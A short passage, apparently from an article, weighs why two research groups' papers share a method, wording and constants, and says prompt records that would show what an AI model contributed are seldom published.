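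They do not say how the overlap arose, and they give only their side. Two groups working from the same earlier papers could reach the same method, and "prune" is a natural word for shortening a list. The matching constants are harder to explain by chance, because many other values would have worked equally well. A draft could have leaked, or both groups could have used the same AI model, which might have produced similar wording and numbers for each. There is no public evidence for either explanation.

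The usual tests of independence, publication dates and references, would not settle a case like this because they don't show what an AI system contributed. Records of prompts and answers would help, but researchers seldom publish them. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of its 372 mathematical results.
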